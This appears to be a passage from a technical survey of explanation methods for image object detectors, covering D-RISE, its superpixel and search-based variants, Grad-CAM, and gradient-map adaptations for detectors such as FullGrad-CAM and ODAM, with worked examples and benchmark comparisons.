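D-RISE finds the target in a new list of boxes by taking the maximum score over all proposals, but it does not record which box produced that score. In the column of trucks, a mask that hides the target leaves the truck behind it as the best match, with a score of 0.29. Another mask might distort the target's own box until it also scores 0.29. D-RISE gives both masks the same weight, even though the detector loses the target only under the first.

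The saliency map can highlight the wrong vehicle when a neighbouring vehicle's proposal contributes to the score. For example, a target truck, its neighbour and a patch of grass might each be visible in half of the masks. If the score is 0.68 whenever the target is visible, 0.29 when only the neighbour is visible and 0 when both are hidden, RISE's averages are 0.68 for the target, 0.49 for the neighbour and 0.41 for the grass. The neighbour looks more important than the grass, even though the detector can find the target without the neighbour. The neighbour's proposal also reduces the target's lead over the grass from 0.34 to 0.27.

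A detector that used the neighbour as context, for instance because trucks often appear in columns, could produce a similar map. Without running the detector again, a user could tell the two cases apart by recording which proposal was selected for each mask, or by counting only proposals whose IoU with the target exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. However, a strict threshold would also reject the correct box of a very small object if the box shifted by 2 pixels.

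The problem arises only when boxes overlap, because a neighbour with an IoU of 0 gets a score of 0. It should therefore be rare for vehicles parked well apart and more common in columns, crowds and harbours, especially in images taken from a low angle.

### A comparison on industrial detectors

Neighbouring objects of the same class also distort the tests used to compare explanation methods. In *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) tested a picture of two people beside a robot arm. They removed the 10% of pixels that a saliency map marked as most important for one person, but the highest "human" score in the image stayed high because the detector still found the other person. Their D-Deletion score corrects this by counting only proposals that have the right class and whose overlap with the target's box, measured by IoU,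 exceeds a set threshold.

They used it to compare LIME, RISE and D-RISE on YOLOv8 in two industrial settings. One dataset had 96 images of a person working with a robot arm, 18 of them for testing, with at most one person and one gripper per image. The other had seven images, all taken from directly above a table where a robot assembles battery kits. Because there were so few, they explained detections in all seven, including the ones used for training.

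On the images with one object per class, the methods differed little. D-RISE had an average D-Deletion score of 0.044, LIME 0.048 and RISE 0.065. LIME did better on people, whose bodies cover several of its patches of similar pixels, and worse on the small gripper. The differences were much larger for the individual batteries, several of which lay side by side on the table:

| Method, individual batteries | Ordinary deletion | D-Deletion | Pointing game |
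|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.755 | 0.281 | 32% |
| RISE | 0.766 | 0.436 | 1% |
| D-RISE | 0.621 | 0.031 | 100% |

RISE and LIME produced one map for the whole class, so the hottest point usually lay on a battery other than the one being explained. Even D-RISE scores poorly under ordinary deletion, because removing one battery leaves the others in view. Under D-Deletion, removing the pixels D-RISE had marked quickly eliminated the detection of the target battery. The seven pictures are laid out like an overhead view of parked vehicles, but the camera, lighting and background hardly changed. They show why the score must include the box, but are too few to establish how well D-RISE would work on aerial images.

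Andres and colleagues also had to change the similarity score. The standard YOLOv8 software returns only the most probable class for each box, not the full class vector, so they dropped the cosine factor and multiplied the box's IoU by the score returned with it. A proposal in the right place therefore keeps its full weight even if the mask has changed its class. A map of a tank would then show why the detector found something there, but might leave out the features that distinguish the tank from a truck.

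The researchers also tried hiding one square window at a time. Windows of 32 or 64 pixels gave no explanation for the people in the robot images, presumably because hiding such a small part never affected the detection. The averages for this method exclude those failures, so they look better than they should.

### Masks that follow the outlines in the image

The square cells of D-RISE don't follow the outlines of objects, so a cell may cover half a wheel and half the road. A single grid size also has to serve for both near and distant objects. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, report that D-RISE gave good maps only when they adjusted its settings to each object. Their method, D-CLOSE, builds masks from superpixels, the patches of similar pixels that LIME also uses. It divides the image at five levels, from 150 large superpixels to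 2,400 small ones, and draws 800 random masks at each level, 4,000 in all. It uses the same similarity score as D-RISE and takes the maximum in the same way.

D-CLOSE then divides each pixel's total by the number of times the pixel was actually visible, which removes the noise that arises in RISE from dividing by the expected number. This leaves one map $S_k$ for each level. D-CLOSE combines them step by step, starting with

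$$A_1 = (S_1 + S_2)\,S_2$$

and then adding and multiplying by each further map in the same way. The multiplication exaggerates differences. If one pixel scores 0.8 at all five levels and another scores 0.4, the final values are about 2.2 and 0.27, so a ratio of two to one has become eight to one. The map looks much cleaner, although the detector has supplied no new evidence.

On COCO with the YOLOX detector, D-CLOSE reduced the deletion score from D-RISE's 0.043 to 0.027 and raised insertion from 0.81 to 0.91. The share of the map's heat that fell inside the labelled box rose from 11% to 35%. Truong and colleagues tested the components separately, and the results fit the arithmetic above. Superpixels alone accounted for about 10.4 of the 11.2 percentage points by which D-CLOSE improved the difference between insertion and deletion, so the finer masks seem to have made the map more faithful.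 They barely changed the share of heat inside the box, which rose mainly when the researchers combined the levels.

D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object on an Nvidia T4 processor, compared with 99 seconds for D-RISE. If running time is proportional to the number of masks, using 4,000 masks instead of 5,000 accounts for about two thirds of that saving.

D-MFPP, which Andres and colleagues introduced in their industrial study, also uses superpixels at several scales but keeps the plain weighted sum. It worked better than D-RISE with few masks and slightly worse with many. On the robot images, its D-Deletion score with 500 masks was 0.051, compared with 0.070 for D-RISE. With 10,000 masks, D-RISE reached 0.039 and D-MFPP 0.047. The researchers attribute D-MFPP's worse result with many masks to superpixels that join important pixels to unimportant ones, which adding masks cannot separate. The ranking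 is uncertain because the test used 18 images, and D-MFPP did worse with 1,000 masks than with 500, which suggests that chance had a noticeable effect.

### Mixing random and superpixel masks

*D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) combines both kinds of mask, taking a chosen share from the random grids of RISE and the rest from superpixels, then sums them with the D-RISE weights. The European Defence Fund paid for part of the work, but Andres and Del Ser ran their tests with YOLOv8 on everyday photographs from COCO. They compared all four methods with 5,000 masks and again with 500.

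| Method | Masks | D-Deletion (lower is better) | D-Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.228 | 0.831 | 91.1% |
| D-RISE | 500 | 0.255 | 0.802 | 73.6% |
| D-CLOSE | 5,000 | 0.139 | 0.856 | 97.4% |
| D-CLOSE | 500 | 0.146 | 0.853 | 96.1% |
| D-MFPP | 5,000 | 0.118 | 0.858 | 98.4% |
| D-MFPP | 500 | 0.137 | 0.853 | 96.8% |
| D-CRISP, 25% random | 5,000 | 0.119 | 0.859 | 97.4% |
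| D-CRISP, 25% random | 500 | 0.139 | 0.850 | 91.5% |

With 500 masks, all three superpixel methods beat D-RISE with 5,000. For YOLOv3 on the V100, using a tenth of the masks would cut the 70 seconds to about 7, plus the time to compute the superpixels. D-CRISP is little more accurate than D-MFPP and scores lower in the pointing game when masks are few. Its advantage is that the same random masks can be reused for every image. Generating 5,000 of them took about 78 seconds, but only once, whereas superpixel masks must be recomputed for each image. The published timings exclude the detector runs, which D-CRISP does not reduce for a given number of masks.

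The averages probably overstate the gap between D-RISE and the others. People make up about 30% of the labelled objects, and when Andres and Del Ser gave each class equal weight, the D-Deletion scores became 0.101 for D-RISE and 0.071 for D-CRISP. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from following the outlines in the image. The superpixel baselines used five scales while D-RISE used a single grid, so giving D-RISE several grid sizes might have closed part of the gap. Andres and Del Ser suggest multi-scale random masks as future work.

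Superpixels can fail where colour boundaries don't match object boundaries. In one photograph, the detector found a person's reflection in a mirror. The superpixel methods highlighted the whole mirror, although the reflection filled less than about 30% of it. D-RISE focused on the head. None of these studies tested whether the same error is common in military images, but it could be, because camouflage is designed to blur the boundary between a vehicle and its background, and thermal images often contain large areas of similar brightness.

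Their results by object size don't settle the matter for aerial images either. D-CRISP had the best D-Deletion score on "small" objects, at 0.077 against 0.175 for D-RISE. But that group included boxes of up to 66,636 square pixels (about 258 by 258 pixels), far larger than the vehicles of a few dozen pixels typical of drone footage.

### Reducing the number of detector runs

In video, a map from one frame can be reused for the next. In *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024) run D-RISE on the first frame only. Their tool, IncX, then tracks the object's box and shifts and scales the map to match. For each frame, it also searches for a set of high-scoring pixels that is enough for the detector to find the object when everything else is hidden. This search takes a few detector runs and provides some check on the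 transferred map.

In the paper's table, which covers four sets of driving videos and three detectors, IncX was more than 100 times faster than D-RISE only once, when the time for Faster R-CNN fell from 171 seconds to 1.1. On the NuScenes videos, it was about 6 to 9 times faster. The paper nevertheless describes IncX as two orders of magnitude faster in most cases. Insertion scores stayed within 5% of those for D-RISE. Deletion scores were mostly close too, except for the transformer detector RT-DETR on NuScenes, where the score rose from 0.030 to 0.118.

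IncX assumes that the object is rigid, does not rotate and stays unobstructed. These assumptions suit a car on the road ahead better than a vehicle seen from a circling drone or a tank turning its turret. A shifted map is also an extrapolation, so if the detector starts to rely on a different part of the vehicle during the video, the map will continue to highlight the old part. The search for sufficient pixels may then return a larger set, but it will not correct the map.

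Other methods reduce the number of runs within a single image. In *You Only Explain Once*, Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) search for sufficient pixels for all detected objects simultaneously and report using a tenth as many queries as their baseline when there are ten objects. This does not imply a tenfold reduction over D-RISE, which already shares its runs among all detections in an image.

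*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces random masks with a search. It divides the image into regions and looks for the order of restoring them that brings the detection back fastest. The usual greedy search tests every remaining region, keeps the best one and repeats. For 100 regions it needs 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 tests, about as many as D-RISE has masks, and doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the tests. PhaseWin tests all remaining regions once per phase, keeps the best one and discards those that contribute much less. It then compares only a small group of promising regions before the next phase. With fixed settings, the number of tests PhaseWin needs grows in proportion to the number of regions.

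Gu and colleagues tested PhaseWin on Grounding DINO and Florence-2, two models that can locate objects from a text description. They report that it was almost as faithful as greedy search and performed better than any method without such a search. That lead needs some caution because a search for the most effective order in which to restore regions optimizes nearly the same quantity that the insertion score measures. The proof that PhaseWin stays close to greedy search also assumes that adding regions never weakens the evidence for the object, but a detector may lose confidence when misleading background is restored.

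*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites HSIC Attribution, which estimates how strongly the score depends on each region and uses random masks more efficiently than plain averaging. The paper criticises such methods, including D-RISE, for usually reducing the result to one number per region. If a detector recognises a truck only when it can see both the cab and the cargo bed, both regions get a high value, but the map doesn't show that the detector needs them together.

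## How Grad-CAM builds a heatmap from gradients

D-RISE and related methods run a detector hundreds or thousands of times to find which pixels matter. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) runs the model once and then computes how strongly each feature map inside the network affects the score. It adds up the feature maps in proportion to these effects and enlarges the result to the size of the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for classifiers, extending an earlier technique that worked only for networks of one design.

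### Class activation mapping

The earlier technique, class activation mapping (CAM), needs a classifier with a very simple final stage. After the last convolutional layer, the network replaces each feature map with its average value, a step known as global average pooling. A single fully connected layer then multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the products to get the score for a class. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells, and $w^c_k$ the weight of that feature map for class $c$. Leaving out a constant term, the score is

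$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

Both expressions contain the same products in a different order. In the second one, the inner sum gives a single number for each cell. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, use these numbers as the saliency map:

$$L^c_{\text{CAM}} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k$$

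Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four cells. One map responds to wheels and the other to leaves. For the class "truck", the wheel map has a weight of 2 and the leaf map has a weight of −1.

| Cell | Wheel map | Leaf map | CAM value for "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom left | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| bottom right | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The four CAM values average 1.5, which is the score for "truck". For this kind of network, the map is therefore a complete breakdown of the score by location in the last feature maps.

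Many classifiers of the time had several fully connected layers at the end, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain the networks on 1.3 million images. This reduced accuracy. The share of ImageNet validation images where the top-ranked class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, an older network. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet lowered its error to 44.9%. Retraining is also a problem for anyone who wants to explain a model already in service, because the map describes the retrained network and not the original.

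### Gradients in place of learned weights

Grad-CAM needs no such changes. It replaces the weight $w^c_k$ with a number that one can compute for any network in which gradients flow from the score back to the feature maps. After a normal run on the image, one takes the score $y^c$ for the chosen class, before the network converts scores into probabilities, and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map. The weight of a feature map is its average gradient:

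$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero by the function ReLU:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image, usually by interpolating between neighbouring cells, and rescales its values to fit a colour scale.

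In a network built for CAM, CAM and Grad-CAM agree. If one cell of the wheel map rises by 1, the map's average rises by 1/4 and the score by 2/4. The gradient is therefore 0.5 in every cell of the wheel map and −0.25 in every cell of the leaf map. Before the negative value is set to zero, the Grad-CAM values are −0.5, 0, 1.5 and 0.5, a quarter of the CAM values in the table. The colour scale removes this constant factor.

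In other networks, the weight is an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as a partial linearization, meaning that it treats the score as changing linearly with the feature map. The gradient measures only how the score responds to very small changes in that map. If either the cab or the cargo bed of a truck alone is enough for a high score, slightly weakening the response to one of them may hardly change the score, so both can get small weights. RISE also understates such evidence, but some of its masks hide both parts at once.

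The score $y^c$ can be any differentiable output of the network, so researchers can apply the method to the outputs of a detector. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to single words in image captions.

### Why one backward pass is enough

Backpropagation, which also supplies gradients during training, calculates all the gradients in a single pass. It starts at the score and works backwards, using the effects already calculated for one layer's values to calculate those of the layer before it. For Grad-CAM, it can stop at the chosen feature maps, before reaching the image. The gradients could also be measured by changing each internal value slightly and running the later layers again, but this would take 100,352 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells.

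A map therefore takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Even if the backward part took as long as the forward pass, a map would take no longer than two of the thousands of runs that RISE needs. Explaining a second class in the same image requires only another backward pass. Grad-CAM also involves no random sampling, so its maps don't vary between runs as RISE's do.

### The choice of layer

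Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it offers the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. Its feature maps respond to large structures, such as parts of objects, and still record where those structures are in the image. The fully connected layers after it lose that spatial arrangement.

The disadvantage is that the heatmap is coarse. For a 224-pixel image, each cell in VGG16's 14 by 14 grid corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide, and enlarging the map adds no detail. Selvaraju and colleagues found that object outlines made from the maps missed the thin frames of bicycles, and they attribute this to the low resolution. A truck smaller than one cell would appear at best as a blob larger than the truck.

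An earlier layer has smaller cells, but its feature maps respond to edges and textures that many objects share. In tests on AlexNet, VGG16 and a 200-layer ResNet, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" became less accurate in earlier layers. In the ResNet, the heatmaps changed little between most neighbouring layers but much more where the network shrinks its grid. Beyond that point, they no longer separated the cat from the dog beside it. The averaging step probably contributes, because more processing lies between an early layer and the score. The same pattern can therefore affect the score differently in different places, and a single average hides those differences.

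A user looking for small vehicles may still prefer an earlier layer. But the layer is a setting of the explanation method, and two layers of the same model can give different maps for the same output.

### What the negative values would show

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to show only what supports the class. They argue that negative areas probably belong to other objects. They tested this on ImageNet by drawing a box around the highlighted area and comparing it with the labelled box. The error was 59.7% with the negative values removed and 75.0% with them kept. The result supports removing negative values when locating objects, but the experiment didn't test whether the resulting map fully accounts for the score.

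In the truck example, the cell with leaves has a value of −0.5 and the empty cell has a value of 0. Grad-CAM sets negative values to 0, so the two cells look the same on the map even though the leaves lowered the score. If a camouflage net reduced a model's score for "tank", an ordinary Grad-CAM map could not show an analyst that the net was the cause. If the weighted sum is negative everywhere, the map is blank. Reversing the sign of the gradients before computing the map recovers the discarded values. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing the highlighted content should make the network more confident in the class.

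The colour scale also hides the size of the score. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog and a cat too slightly for a person to notice, but VGG16 then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They interpret this as robustness to such attacks. The result also means that a clear, well-placed map for a class is not evidence that the network considers the class likely.

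### Where averaging the gradients goes wrong

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging step. Suppose a 2-by-2 feature map has the value 4 in its top-left cell and 0 elsewhere. Its gradients are −1 in the top-left cell and +1 in the other three, so their average is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = +0.5.

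| Cell | Value | Gradient | Grad-CAM (value × average gradient) | Value × own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 4 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| each of the others | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that the network ends in one fully connected layer with no pooling before it. The gradients are then the learned weights, and the pattern in the top-left cell lowers the score by 4 points. Grad-CAM still marks that cell as the most important evidence for the class, because the average includes three positive gradients from cells where the pattern does not occur.

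The reverse error is also possible. If the gradients were +3 in the top-left cell and −1 in the others, their average would be 0 and the map would be blank, although the top-left cell adds 12 to the score.

Such gradients can occur because a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position. For example, a network might treat a smooth grey area as evidence for "ship" at the bottom of a picture, where the area is usually water, and as evidence against "ship" at the top, where it is usually sky. With global average pooling, a feature map has the same weight everywhere, so averaging the gradients loses nothing. This limits the objection considerably, because ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all have the CAM design, and Draelos and Carin prove that for these networks Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the correct breakdown of the score.

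Their alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the average and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

In the example, it gives −4 for the top-left cell, which the usual ReLU then sets to zero. For any network that ends in one fully connected layer, the HiResCAM values at the last convolutional layer add up to the score, apart from the constant term. The proof doesn't cover networks with several layers after the chosen feature maps, such as the standard VGG16, which has three fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method with such a guarantee for every architecture.

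A comparison of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM used 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC and versions of ResNet and DenseNet with the pooling removed. The distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions varied by class, from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. The distance for HiResCAM was always 0 by definition, because its map served as the reference for the true contributions. The experiment shows only that Grad-CAM deviates from the true contributions on real photographs as well as on invented examples.

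Grad-CAM's maps were less faithful than HiResCAM's but often looked better. Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who for most classes judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also matched hand-drawn outlines of the objects slightly better, with an average IoU on the ResNet version of 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object should never be used to test an explanation, because a model may have used railway tracks to recognise a train.

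### A network that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the averaging problem on a network with a known blind area. They trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet and permanently set to zero all the connections from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not influence the output. The network still had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87% of images. When they gave it pictures with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind part, Grad-CAM highlighted much of the blind part too.

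Grad-CAM can highlight areas that are disconnected from the class score because it uses a single weight for each feature map. If a pattern supports the class in the upper part of the image, its feature map gets a positive weight, which Grad-CAM applies everywhere else the pattern occurs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever there is any activity, even in a disconnected half. Several later variants of Grad-CAM share this weakness. HiResCAM avoids it because a disconnected cell has a gradient of 0, so its value is also 0.

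The same experiment also shows a limit of HiResCAM. The disconnected rows make up 64% of the feature map's height, but only 24% of the image cannot affect the score, because each cell of a deep layer depends on pixels well beyond its own square. When software enlarges a HiResCAM map of this network to cover the image, the lower 64% is blank, including a wide band of pixels that can still affect the score. HiResCAM's guarantee applies only to cells of the last feature maps, so a user cannot rely on the enlarged map to show which pixels affect the score.

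### Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail to the coarse map by combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which carries gradients back to the pixels and drops negative ones at each ReLU layer. Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures of edges and textures, but they look almost the same for every class. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiply the guided backpropagation picture, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog. The detail comes entirely from guided backpropagation. Draelos and Carin note that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both failed a test that Grad-CAM passed, because they still gave convincing pictures when the network's weights were randomized.

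Grad-CAM++, a later variant, changes how the gradients of a feature map combine into its weight. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all cells, so a pattern that matters in only a few cells gets a small weight. If an image contains several objects of the same class, the smaller ones can fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and computes a weighted sum of the rest, $\sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij})$, with coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ that depend on how the gradient changes with the cell's value. This could help with a column of vehicles at different distances. But it still applies one weight to the whole feature map, so the objection to Grad-CAM remains. In the four-cell example, Grad-CAM++ drops the gradient of −1 and keeps the three of +1, and the top-left cell stays positive.

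### Localization results on everyday photographs

Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated Grad-CAM mainly by how well it finds objects. They used the validation images of the 2015 ImageNet localization challenge and a VGG16 classifier trained without labelled boxes. For each predicted class, they kept the parts of the map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. The challenge counts an answer as correct only if the class is right and the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled one.

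The comparison included plain gradients, CAM on a retrained VGG16, and c-MWP, which passes the class score back through the network as probabilities. The last column below shows the share of correct answers divided by the share of correctly classified images.

| Method | Localization error, top guess | Localization error, top five guesses | Classification error, top guess | Correct boxes among correctly classified images |
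|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 61.1% | 51.5% | 30.4% | 55.8% |
| c-MWP | 70.9% | 63.0% | 30.4% | 41.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| CAM | 57.2% | 45.1% | 33.4% | 64.3% |

Grad-CAM has a slightly lower error than CAM for the top guess, but only because the unmodified VGG16 classifies more images correctly. When the predicted class is right, CAM's boxes are slightly better. This supports the main practical claim that a user can get maps of about the same quality without changing or retraining the network. More than a third of the boxes were wrong even when the class was right, and the test images were mostly photographs with one large object.

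Selvaraju and colleagues also ran a modified pointing game on COCO photographs. They made maps for the classifier's five most likely classes and counted a map with a low maximum as a hit if its class was absent from the picture. Grad-CAM reached 70.6% and c-MWP 60.3%. Because of the extra rule, these figures are not comparable with results from the ordinary pointing game. In a later version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a network to outline objects. Its outlines had an IoU of 49.6% with the hand-drawn ones, compared with 44.6% when the starting points came from CAM.

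One of their tests compared the maps with the model's behaviour instead of the labelled objects. On 2,510 photographs, they covered one patch at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and checked whether the patches that changed it most were also the hottest in the map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM agreed with the effect of covering patches better than the older methods did, but the agreement was weak.

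## Applying Grad-CAM to object detectors

Grad-CAM needs one score to differentiate, but a detector produces several scores for each of many proposals. A user has to choose a score, a proposal and a layer before running the method. Even with sensible choices, plain Grad-CAM tends to highlight all similar objects in the image because it averages each feature map's gradients over all positions. Several later methods keep the gradients local to one object.

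### Choosing a score

The gradient of the class score shows what supports a label such as "truck" for a given box. The gradient of the objectness score shows what makes the detector find any object there, and the gradient of a box coordinate shows what moves one edge of the box. A user can also compute a map for a class the detector did not predict. If the detector labelled a tank as a truck, the user can compare the maps for the two classes.

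The confidence score seems a natural choice, but in detectors with an objectness score it mixes two explanations. If confidence is the product of the objectness $O$ and the class probability $P$, its gradient is

$$\nabla (O P) = O\,\nabla P + P\,\nabla O$$

With $O = 0.9$ and $P = 0.5$, the class gradients have a weight of 0.9 and the objectness gradients 0.5. The combined map does not show which of the two caused a region to be highlighted. Computing separate maps for the class and objectness scores avoids this and requires only one more backward pass.

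For box coordinates, the sign of the gradient determines which features the saliency map highlights. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, worked mainly with FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts the distances from a point to the four edges of the box. A positive gradient marks features that push an edge outwards, and these tend to lie at the extremes of the object. Reversing the sign highlights features that pull the edge inwards, usually further inside the object. Some detectors instead output the position of the left edge in the image. A higher value then moves that edge to the right and shrinks the box, so a positive gradient marks features that pull the edge inwards.

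### Choosing a proposal and a layer

Non-maximum suppression deletes boxes but doesn't change the scores of those it keeps, so a user can explain a final detection by noting which proposal survived and differentiating its score. The full list of proposals also lets the user explain boxes that the detector discarded, such as a weak proposal or a duplicate.

The choice of layer depends on the detector's design. YOLOv5 has separate branches for small, medium and large objects. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identifies the branch that produced each detection, because the gradient in the last layer of the other branches is zero and the map would be blank.

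Faster R-CNN cuts out each candidate region and resamples its features to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. A Grad-CAM map computed after this step covers only the region itself, so it can't show that a road or a neighbouring vehicle influenced the detection. Liu and colleagues used the last convolutional layer before this step to cover the whole image, but the resampling still left grid-like patterns in the gradients.

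Zhao and Chan compared several layers of FCOS and Faster R-CNN and found smoother, more concentrated maps in later layers. According to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Grad-CAM may be less stable in early and middle layers because the gradients there can vary erratically.

### Why plain Grad-CAM highlights both trucks

Many one-stage detectors end in a 1 by 1 convolution, which computes each cell's outputs from the values in that cell alone. As Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *G-CAME*, the gradient of one box's score is therefore nonzero at only one cell in the last feature maps.

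Suppose a 20 by 20 feature map responds to truck cabs, and two trucks lie in different cells. The left truck's class score has a gradient of 0.8 in its own cell and 0 in the other 399. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to 0.8/400 = 0.002 and multiplies every cell of the map by this weight.

| Cell | Value | Gradient of the left truck's score | Grad-CAM (value × average gradient) | Value × own gradient |
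|---|---|---|---|---|
| left truck | 5 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 4 |
| right truck | 6 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |
| background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight is tiny, but the colour scale stretches the map to its full range, so both trucks are highlighted. The right truck appears hotter than the left one, although the value in its cell has no effect on the left truck's score. Using an earlier layer doesn't solve the problem. With two 3 by 3 convolutions between the chosen layer and the score, the gradient covers up to 25 cells, but averaging still discards their positions.

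Petsiuk and colleagues had trouble applying Grad-CAM to YOLOv3. They explain that the method there amounts to taking the one feature map that contains the chosen detection, and that this map also contains other detections.

### FullGrad-CAM and FullGrad-CAM++

FullGrad-CAM, which Liu and colleagues developed, leaves out the average and multiplies each cell by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does for classifiers. For the class score $y^m$ of detection $m$, the map is

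$$S_m = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Big)$$

FullGrad-CAM++ also sets negative gradients to zero before the multiplication:

$$S^{*}_m = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^m}{\partial A^k}\Big) \odot A^k\Big)$$

In the truck example, both give 4 for the left truck and 0 for the right one. Liu and colleagues rescaled each detection's map and added the maps together to get one per image. A user who wants to explain a single detection can skip that step.

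One study trained YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN on driving scenes and compared their saliency maps with the eye movements of people searching the same scenes for vehicles. Forty-nine people viewed one set of 160 images, and 27 viewed another. The FullGrad maps resembled the gaze maps more closely than the plain versions did. For Faster R-CNN on images without hidden vehicles, the correlation with the gaze maps was 0.50 for FullGrad-CAM and 0.11 for Grad-CAM.

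The faithfulness results were much less favourable. Liu and colleagues define their deletion score as the drop in confidence, so a higher value is better, unlike in the D-RISE paper. When they explained one randomly chosen object in each COCO photograph, FullGrad-CAM scored 0.407 on deletion and 0.005 on insertion, compared with 0.647 and 0.129 for plain Grad-CAM. They nevertheless conclude that the new methods can be more faithful than the older ones. Some of their results support this, such as the insertion scores of FullGrad-CAM++ with Faster R-CNN on driving scenes, but the COCO results do not.

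The FullGrad maps may mark too small an area. If only one cell has a nonzero value, the map marks a single square and ranks all other pixels equally. Removing this square from a large truck leaves most of the truck visible. The cell's value also depends on a much larger area of the image than the square covers. An experiment with YOLOv5s on the driving scenes supports this explanation. Smoothing the gradients and the final map raised the insertion score from 0.010 to 0.081 and the deletion score from 0.45 to 0.56.

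The gaze maps usually had higher insertion scores than the gradient maps, although the participants knew nothing about the detectors. Liu and colleagues therefore fitted HAG-XAI, a method with eight adjustable parameters, to the gaze data. HAG-XAI also did better than Grad-CAM on COCO, scoring 0.679 for deletion and 0.160 for insertion on randomly chosen objects. However, a method that learns to imitate human gaze might be poor at revealing when a detector relies on something people ignore, such as the ground around a vehicle.

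### Smoothing the gradients with ODAM

Zhao and Chan's ODAM (Object Detector Activation Maps) smooths the gradients over an area that depends on the size of the predicted object. For any output $Y^{(p)}$ of a detection $p$, which may be a class score or a box coordinate, the map is

$$H^{(p)} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y^{(p)}}{\partial A^k}\Big) \odot A^k\Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each gradient with a weighted average of those around it. A 3 by 3 blur would turn the single gradient of 0.8 into 0.2 at the left truck's cell, 0.1 in the four cells beside it and 0.05 at the corners. If a large truck covers several cells, its other parts can now appear in the map. However, if the right truck is in the next cell, its score rises from 0 to 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, compared with 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 for the left truck.

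With the FCOS detector on COCO photographs, the highest value in the saliency map fell inside the labelled box for 91.9% of objects with ODAM and 26.7% with Grad-CAM. ODAM also had a higher insertion score than D-RISE and nearly the same deletion score. ODAM took about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks took about three minutes per image.

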